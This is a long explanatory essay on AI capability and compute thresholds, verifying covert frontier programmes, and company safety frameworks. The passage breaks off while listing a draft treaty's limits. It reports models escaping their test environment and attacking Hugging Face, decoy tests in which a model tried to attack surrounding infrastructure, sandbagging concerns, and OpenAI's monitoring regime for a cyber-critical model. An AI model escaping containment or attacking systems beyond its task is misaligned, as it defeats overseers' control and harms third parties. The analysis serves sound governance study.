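# Covert AI programmes and critical capability thresholds: what would count as a critical threat, and why a late response matters

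## What a capability threshold is, and when an AI programme counts as covert

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which a severe risk is considered present and a set response is required. Some AI companies include such thresholds in their safety policies, and researchers have proposed international agreements built around similar limits. Thresholds are simplest to apply when developers test their own models and report the results. This approach fails when a programme is covert, meaning that its owner, whether a company or a state, hides the AI development from the authority entitled to know about it.

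The models at issue are frontier models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, defines them as general-purpose models that can perform many tasks at least as well as the most advanced models of the day. That standard rises each time a stronger model appears, whereas a capability threshold stays at the level where it was set.

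### The test and the response

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into protected computers. Common Dreams, an American news site, described one that OpenAI ran in July 2026. The company tested several of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well an AI can carry out complex cyberattacks in controlled conditions, after making them less likely to refuse such requests. Refusals would have hidden what the models could do. Reducing them is one part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools and further training. A poor score can result from a weak model or from weak elicitation, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

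A threshold joins such a result to a consequence. Its authors have to describe the ability, say what evidence would establish it, and name the response: tighter security, say, or a delay to release. They do this beforehand because the day of the result is a bad day to start the argument. By then the developer has paid for the model, a competitor may be close behind, and the people who must decide have every reason to read an ambiguous score kindly. The highest such level is the critical threshold, where the response restricts development itself as well as release. (Companies' own labels do not always carry that meaning. OpenAI's top level is "Critical" with a capital, the rating it gave its GPT-6 Astra model for cybersecurity in September 2026.)

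A company holds both the model and the test, so it can act on the score directly. A monitoring regime, meaning the rules, inspectors and instruments a government or group of states uses to check what AI developers do, has to act on whatever it can observe. The finding that obliges it to act is its trigger, which may not closely match the ability people are worried about. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models directly, and current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not good enough to prove anything to another party. Outsiders could verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has and how it divides that power between uses, where the machines are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed an agreed testing protocol.

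A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation or the number of chips, used as a stand-in for a limit on capability. It is appealing because inspectors can count chips, but they cannot tell what a model can do by looking at the building that houses it. Whether compute is a good stand-in for capability is a separate dispute.

### Two senses of "rogue"

During OpenAI's July test, models escaped their enclosed environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Many news outlets described them as "going rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that the phrase confuses autonomy with a faulty reward function (a badly chosen score for the model to pursue). In her view, the models were doing a task they had the instructions and access to do.

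The dispute concerns an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. A developer that evades oversight is rogue in a different sense, and either can occur without the other. A hidden laboratory might have a perfectly obedient model, whereas OpenAI published an account of its own agents going far beyond what anyone wanted. The developer's conduct is what makes a programme covert, but a model that escaped control inside a hidden laboratory would combine both problems, and nobody outside would be able to help.

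### Who might hide, and what an overseer can see

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asked how governments could check compliance with an international ban on certain AI research, and named three types of actor that might break it. Each type hides something different, so an overseer has to look for different things.

The first is a secret state project, which Scher compares to a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It is good at security, it may have its own undeclared data centres, and the verifying authority may not know that it exists. An overseer starts with methods that don't need the suspect's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite and infrared imagery, power consumption, customs records, large financial transactions and whistleblowers. These can point to a large computing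 site but reveal much less about what happens in it. Energy readings can give a rough estimate of the computation a facility performs, though Wasil and colleagues concede that such coarse readings may catch only large violations.

The overseer needs to get inside a facility to learn more, and a state can refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention does give members the right to have any facility in a member state inspected at short notice, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no member has ever used it. He also thinks AI research is harder to find than past secret weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips, and chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

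A known company poses almost the reverse problem. Scher describes an established developer that is highly competent and generally law-abiding. The narrower case that matters for thresholds is a well-known company concealing a single test result or an internal deployment, meaning the use of a model inside the organisation that built it. The overseer knows the address, the senior staff and roughly the hardware, and with legal access it could do much more. Scher's catalogue of 28 possible checks includes automated review of research code, sworn statements from several employees in different divisions, tests of the company's models for gains in ability that its declared research does not explain, and full-time auditors on the premises, like the resident inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

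Without legal access, an overseer sees only what the company shows it. In the United States, this leaves a gap for models that companies do not release. PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes a presidential order that provides for a government review of powerful models before their public release. The signed order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier draft. A model that a company keeps for its own use need not undergo it. After the July incident, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted by Common Dreams, called for regulation that covers the most powerful models deployed inside companies. The incident involved an unreleased OpenAI model that the company described as more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol. The public knows the model was involved because OpenAI disclosed it.

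The last category is the small group operating outside the law, which Scher describes as rogue academics and researchers with few resources, perhaps driven by ideology. He expects them to progress slowly or through some new approach to AI, if they progress at all. An overseer may see none of their equipment. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and an "H100-equivalent" is a unit of computing capacity based on that chip.) He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

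That figure covers only the compute needed to work out an idea. Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times as much. Many ideas that work in small experiments also fail in large ones, so a group that wants to push the frontier needs more machines, which makes it easier to notice. Until then, watching people is more useful to an overseer than watching hardware. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter to frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for an overseer to know something about them. An ideological group might also reveal itself by publishing its results. Scher adds that the advantage of watching people shrinks as AI systems take over the research, because software is easier to copy than experts and harder to find.

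The same test result could thus be hidden from an overseer for different reasons. With the state project, the overseer may not know the project exists. With the company, it knows whom to ask but may have no right to an answer. With the small group, it might have every legal power it wants, including a search warrant, but not know where to search.

### From crossing to effective response

The sequence from a new ability to an effective response has four points. The crossing is when a model acquires the ability, whether or not anybody has tested for it. Detection is when the monitoring authority learns of it. Decision is when those in charge choose an action. Effective response is when that action has worked, so that the training run has stopped or the necessary defences are in place.

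Two intervals matter most. Detection lag runs from the crossing to detection. Warning time runs from detection to the point after which no response can prevent the harm. If *H* is the whole interval from the crossing to that last point and *L* is the detection lag, the warning time is *H* − *L*. The authority succeeds only if the time it takes to decide, *D*, and the time its action takes to work, *R*, fit inside what remains:

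*D* + *R* ≤ *H* − *L*

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the harm becomes unpreventable 200 days after the threshold is crossed, and the authority learns of the crossing on day 140. It then has 60 days to respond. If its members need 30 days to agree and the measure takes another 45 to work, the response comes 15 days too late, even though no one has been idle. It would come just in time if the members agreed in 15 days, or if the authority learned of the crossing on day 125.

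A covert developer affects *L* by concealing test results. In an open programme, the authority may learn of a crossing at the time of the developer's own test, or soon after, because the result goes straight to the authority. If a company conceals the result, it knows about the crossing but the authority has not started to respond. There can also be an earlier delay, which honest reporting rules cannot remove, between the crossing and the developer's discovery of it, since a company that tests every few months may be using a model past the threshold without realising.

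Wasil and colleagues ask that verification give "early and reliable" warning, meaning that a violation would very probably be detected, and before a nation has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage. The inequality suggests a stricter definition of "early", because a warning that precedes the harm can still be useless if it leaves less time than *D* + *R*. How fast detection needs to be therefore depends on how long the authority takes to decide.

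### What governments have agreed so far

No treaty sets a capability or compute threshold for AI, and no international body has the right to inspect a developer. In the United States, the nearest thing to a common set of commitments is the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

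CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the accord agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of the commitments CNA lists sets a capability level at which a company must stop, and each company hires its own auditor.

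Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the United States and China would hold the first meeting of their AI dialogue by November. They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. If it happens, that exchange would help with a common method of evaluation, but it would not oblige either side to show the other its results.

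The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November added two items, both with few details. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that included this ("SI", for superintelligence, is the administration's preferred term), and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details to report about what the guardrails would contain, when they would start or how they would apply. On the same trip Trump had declared his opposition to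 "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so the phrase is unlikely to mean an inspectorate with powers over American companies.

A US-China AI incident channel would also need a threshold. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. If a hidden model crossed a capability threshold without any visible effect, neither government would have an incident to report.

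The lack of a regime also affects what "covert" can mean today. Secrecy is normal in business and defence, and a programme is covert only if it is hidden from an authority with a right to know about it. A company that does not disclose an internal model may currently be breaking no rule. A state that builds one in secret deceives its rivals, but no international inspector exists to check for such programmes. Much of the discussion of covert programmes is therefore about agreements that do not yet exist and how to get states and companies to comply with them.

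No covert frontier programme is publicly known to exist. Scher's secret Manhattan Project is a hypothetical. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, mentions the idea that China might have a secret advantage in AI, but as one of the anxieties that drive American policy, and she points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. The lack of known cases is some evidence against a very large state project, which would need buildings, power and chips in quantities that intelligence agencies look for. It is very weak evidence against a cluster of eight chips, and it shows only that no insider has disclosed any unreported test results at a company.

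## The case for defining the threat by what a model can do

An overseer has to define the threat before it can decide where to look for a hidden programme. The companies that build frontier models mostly define it by what a model can do. A model that can coach an untrained person through making a pathogen is dangerous no matter who built it or how little it cost, while a data centre full of chips harms nobody if the model running on them can do nothing dangerous.

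OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written a safety policy that defines threats by what a model can do, and they compare methods through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, surveyed such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that companies typically set out when they would test, committed to drawing out a model's full abilities in the tests, and named conditions under which they would halt development.

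One reason to set the limit on ability is that the methods for reaching it keep changing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the company's High and Critical levels, observes that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than earlier methods needed. A limit on ability would still apply to a model built this way, provided somebody ran the test, while a limit on the amount of training might let it through. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with laws such as the EU AI Act, explains that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

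Unlike a count of chips, knowing what a model can do also helps in choosing a response and deciding what to do first. If a model can find flaws in software, its maintainers need time to fix them. If the model can help with a biological weapon, the developer might train it to refuse and watch for users who get round the refusals.

Defining the threat by what a model can do is useful to a monitoring regime because the same definition applies to every kind of developer, including a secret state project, a company withholding a test result and a small group with a few machines. Chips, spending and secrecy still matter under this definition, but as evidence of a capability. Even if an authority has to act on that evidence alone, it needs to know which capabilities it is looking for.

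### From a threat to a threshold

OpenAI's framework tracks an ability only if it has a plausible causal path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tests must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks because it did not meet these criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research subjects, noting that an attacker would still need fissile material and that nobody can study the problem fully outside classified settings.

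OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons shows how a capability threshold can be derived from a threat scenario. In this scenario, a person or group without a state's resources uses a known agent in an attack. The next step is to identify what stops such people now, which is partly a lack of practical skill, such as not knowing what to do when a laboratory procedure fails. A model that can diagnose the failure may remove that obstacle, while one that only recites textbook facts does not.

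The definition of the ability follows from the bottleneck. A model is High if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means that the help counts only to the extent that the novice could not have managed without the model. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the fixed baseline for comparison. If testers instead compared each new model with the best one already on the market, every model might add only a little, and these small additions could add up to a dangerous level of help without any single model crossing the threshold.

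OpenAI's biological evaluations cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI runs automated tests first and decides beforehand which scores would indicate that a model may have reached the threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, can then ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or an assessment by outside experts.

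The last element is a safety margin. OpenAI's framework does not set a single number for it, but several of the company's choices make an early alarm more likely. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. If a model might be underperforming on purpose (sandbagging), OpenAI can use a cautious upper estimate instead. It also commits to starting work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

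The weakest step is probably the choice of bottleneck, because an evaluator who is wrong about what holds attackers back can make precise measurements of the wrong ability. The choice also depends on the attacker. A state with a weapons programme already employs experts, so a model that brings novices up to a basic standard adds little to its abilities. For a secret state project, an overseer would learn more from a threshold based on the help a model gives experts, which is closer to what OpenAI calls Critical.

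### Where the companies draw their lines

OpenAI uses High for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical for "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". Its framework requires a High model to have strong security controls during development and adequate safeguards before deployment. A Critical model must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In all three domains, OpenAI says it will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

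Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The definitions here come from the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the policy has been at version 3.4 since 8 July. Anthropic labels its two chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

| Domain | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
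|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle through connected equipment without human intervention | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | CB-1: significant help with known weapons. CB-2: significant help with novel weapons |
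| Cyber attack | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No formal threshold |
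| Automation of AI research | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | One level for AI progress well above historical rates, another for full automation of any Google AI research team's work at similar cost | A sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress |

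AI companies use the word "critical" for different levels of danger. Google DeepMind's Critical levels for weapons and cyber attack describe extra help with severe harm, so they are closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. Anthropic's two biological thresholds follow roughly the same division as OpenAI's, between known weapons and new ones. A treaty that borrowed the companies' labels without their definitions would treat similar models very differently.

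OpenAI's requirements at the High threshold also vary by domain, and the differences matter for models that are never released. For biology, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For cyber attack, it adds safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, before large-scale internal use. For AI research, it requires only security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A developer that reached High in AI research and released nothing would have to protect the model from theft, but would have few other duties under that category.

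These definitions date from 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to suit the abilities of future models. The company does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes protections during research, internal deployment and external deployment, but it covers current practice and sets no new thresholds.

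### GPT-6 Astra, from suspicion to release

GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, is the best available example of a capability threshold in use, because the company published its reasoning at several points.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessment. Without waiting for certainty, it paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

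OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August. Detectors now inspected the model's internal activity at every step of its output and passed suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it paged the safety, security and research teams. Those teams had 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, and if they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring required about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. Many Astra workloads were still on hold.

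The designation came on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training.
- The company therefore built a second test from 20 more recent, high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
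- In assessments led by experts, Astra built a chain of attacks that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in well-defended software. There is less published evidence of how broad this ability was. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels", while the announcement describes one browser, one operating system and a set of flaws in a single browser engine. OpenAI may well have tested more. An outsider could check from the announcement that Astra had the right kind of ability, but would have to rely on OpenAI for how widely it extended.

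The effect of the Critical label is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI attributed its two-week pause in some frontier training to the incident, in which Astra had played no part. But it tied other measures directly to the Astra finding, including the strictest security rules for all Astra workloads and monitoring whenever the model ran with tools. Most of these measures began when OpenAI only suspected that Astra was Critical. By the time it declared Astra Critical, OpenAI had decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted its largest training run, for a future version of Astra, four days before the declaration.

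OpenAI offered Astra widely but at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with plans to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the company planted decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

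Whether all this satisfied the framework depends on how one reads the duty to halt. OpenAI had promised to stop further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In 2025 it also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and it seems not to have done so. On a generous reading, OpenAI complied because it worked out a Critical standard in August, paused whatever fell short, and resumed once its controls were ready. On a stricter reading, it did not comply, because smaller-scale work on Astra continued while it was still writing the standard. Both readings fit the published record, and because there was no outside authority to rule on the question, OpenAI judged its own compliance.

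### Research that needs no release

For a hidden programme, automated AI research is the most important of the three thresholds. A company usually has to give outsiders access to a model before anyone can misuse it, but automated research takes place inside the developer's own buildings and produces a better model. A state could also use a secret model for cyber attacks or weapons, but the victims of an attack may notice it, and making a weapon takes materials and people. A laboratory that has automated its own research can keep improving its models for months without doing anything outside the laboratory.

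OpenAI says it tracks this ability partly because a major acceleration in research could bring new abilities and risks faster than its oversight could identify them, including risks to human control of the system itself. Its definition of Critical has a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a measured speed-up in which a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, and the pace must be sustained for several months.

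The lagging indicator is useful as confirmation but comes too late to be a good warning. Suppose that "several months" means twelve weeks. At four weeks a generation, the laboratory would have produced three new generations before the indicator was met, which would have taken 60 weeks at the 2024 pace. How much such a delay matters depends on the speed of AI-driven research, which is disputed. Testers can apply the leading indicator to a single model without waiting, but they have to judge what counts as superhuman research.

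Anthropic's test requires a sustained doubling of speed, so that a year's progress takes six months. A laboratory should reach that sooner than OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. But the test has some of the same difficulty, because a doubling must last a while before anyone can call it sustained. It also measures a whole organisation. A laboratory that hires more staff or buys more chips may speed up for reasons that have little to do with its models, so an assessor has to estimate how fast the same people would have worked without AI. Anthropic has the records to attempt that estimate for itself, but an inspector would need similar records from a laboratory that was hiding them. Google DeepMind took a different approach to the problem of internal use in September 2025, when it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities.

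By late 2026 the leading companies were asking for common limits in this area. OpenAI said in its policy proposals that AI was speeding up the company's own research. It said this fell short of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without people, but was evidence of where things were heading. It wanted governments to agree on ways to measure such progress and on shared safety bars for slowing or stopping development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes speed limits against full recursive self-improvement one of five principles for AI legislation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

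In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argued for another kind of threshold, which would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The plan builds on a 22 November essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which called for developers to agree on what monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each threshold.

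A perplexity threshold is still a limit on what a model can do, but it leaves out the threat scenario. Perplexity measures general skill at prediction, not which dangerous tasks a model has learned, but a developer can calculate it during training, before anyone has designed a test for a particular weapon or attack. It might work alongside the older thresholds as an early prompt to investigate further. It would be a weak substitute for them, because an authority that knew only the score would not know what harm to prepare for.

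### A line that its owner can move

The main objection to the companies' thresholds is that the company writes the definition, judges whether its own model has crossed it, and can change what follows. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI decides a case warrants it. OpenAI can also change its internal arrangements. In late July 2026 it disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most serious risks, and divided the team's biological and cyber work among other teams, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). The framework remained in force, but about a week later the company had to make its most serious finding yet under it.

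OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. According to the same critical review, the framework was still not much of a commitment and, separately, OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities.

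The clearest example of a duty that changed is Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) argued mainly that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research at the frontier. The company had also found capability levels harder to judge than it expected, and the evidence often fell between a clear pass and a clear fail. It also doubted that any single company could meet the strictest security requirements without government help.

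These are serious reasons, and the one about ambiguous evidence counts against any capability threshold, including one a government might write. The argument about competitors is more troubling because Anthropic could have foreseen it when it made the pledge. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard, and a race is the most likely thing to make it hard. Companies and governments that had planned around the pledge learned that it would not hold in a race.

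Anthropic put other commitments in its place. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports with external review, recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to its page of policy versions, Anthropic described its approach as "proportional, iterative, and exportable" from the start, so it can fairly say that it never presented the text as permanent. There is a case for revising rules as evidence comes in, but a correction and a retreat can look alike to outsiders, and the company decides which of them it is making.

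Late in 2026 Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's announcement. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no incident had prompted it. The delay shows that a company can hold back without a firm pledge to pause, but Anthropic's leaders chose it and could have gone ahead without breaking a rule.

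OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company pushes the others to match it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that this can happen, but replies that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence and drawing others along, and that even its best practice falls far short of what the danger requires.

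Defenders of capability thresholds have a good answer to the objection that the company controls the threshold. A government could adopt the same definition, have an independent body run the test, and set out in law what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Developers who cooperate would then no longer judge themselves. Competitors are a harder problem, because a government in a race faces the temptation that Anthropic described, with more at stake.

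A hidden rival makes it harder for a company to decide whether to keep its safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming what another developer has done, which a covert programme is designed to prevent. Anthropic's decision to pause may depend on the size of its lead, which it cannot know if a competitor is working in secret. Either company could keep its safeguards while an unseen rival overtook it, or abandon them because it wrongly believed that a rival existed.

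## The case for defining the threat by computing power

An authority can test a model for dangerous abilities only if it has access to the model, and the owner of a covert programme has every reason to refuse it. Chips and electricity use are harder to hide, and an inspector can measure both before a training run ends. Most researchers who draft international agreements on AI therefore start from a compute threshold.

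The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but it chose to limit computing power because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then the model may be impossible to contain.

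*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why acting after a model is trained is much harder than acting before. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model, so a ban after training has to cover many more machines. Training also leaves copies behind, because developers spread a model across many chips and save it at intervals. The weights of a leading open model, the numbers that make it up, fill only about a terabyte. Barnett considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a government that had destroyed a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to its rivals.

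Computing power is also the easiest ingredient of AI to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast it with data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, so a government can find them, stop a buyer from getting them and measure how much computing they can do. They also come from only a few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures almost all of the advanced processors.

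*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that a dangerous-capability evaluation can miss a danger nobody thought to test for. A limit on computation covers every large training run, including one whose risks nobody foresaw. The drawback is that it also covers harmless runs.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which also drafts treaty proposals, would apply the limit less strictly than MIRI. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of earlier proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. Their own treaty would require audits of any model above the threshold and of its developer's security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could then pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. MIRI would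 ban any run that crosses its upper limit, whatever the resulting model is like.

### Estimating a training run

A developer can estimate the computation in a training run from two numbers. One is *N*, the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model. The other is *D*, the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that the model processes during training. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Total computation *C* is therefore roughly:

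*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

A model with 40 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. (For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, *N* counts only the ones in use.)

An inspector who has not seen the model knows neither number, but can make a separate estimate from the hardware:

*C* = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

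Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend some of their time waiting for data. Suppose that an H100 can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and that utilisation is 40%. A cluster of 10,000 H100s then performs 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and the times work out as follows:

| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
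| 10,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 495 years |

These times depend heavily on the assumptions. MIRI's team calculates that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but roughly doubles the chip's speed. An inspector who relied on the slower figures would overestimate the time a skilled operator needs by a factor of two and a half.

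A compute threshold appeals to an overseer mainly because it can trigger an alarm before the dangerous ability exists. A run on 10,000 chips that is meant to reach 10^26 FLOP passes 10^24 on the third day, with more than nine months of training to go. If the authority learned of the run a month after it began, it could still stop it before there was a finished model to copy. A capability threshold rarely gives such early warning, because testers need a model to test. Smaller runs leave less time to respond, however, and a developer who needed only 10^25 FLOP would finish in a month with the same chips.

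The same arithmetic is a poor guide to how capable the model will be. More computation usually improves a model, and experiments have found regularities in this relationship, known as scaling laws. But the laws predict a score closely related to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and MIRI points out that someone would still have to connect that score to an ability such as conducting AI research. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed. Both are improving quickly, so two training runs of equal size can produce models of very different ability. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models may be dangerous despite needing little computation, and that governing them will take other methods.

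### The limits in the draft agreements

MIRI's proposal is the most detailed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it as a full draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China. Its limits work together:

- A developer may carry out a training run of up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone.
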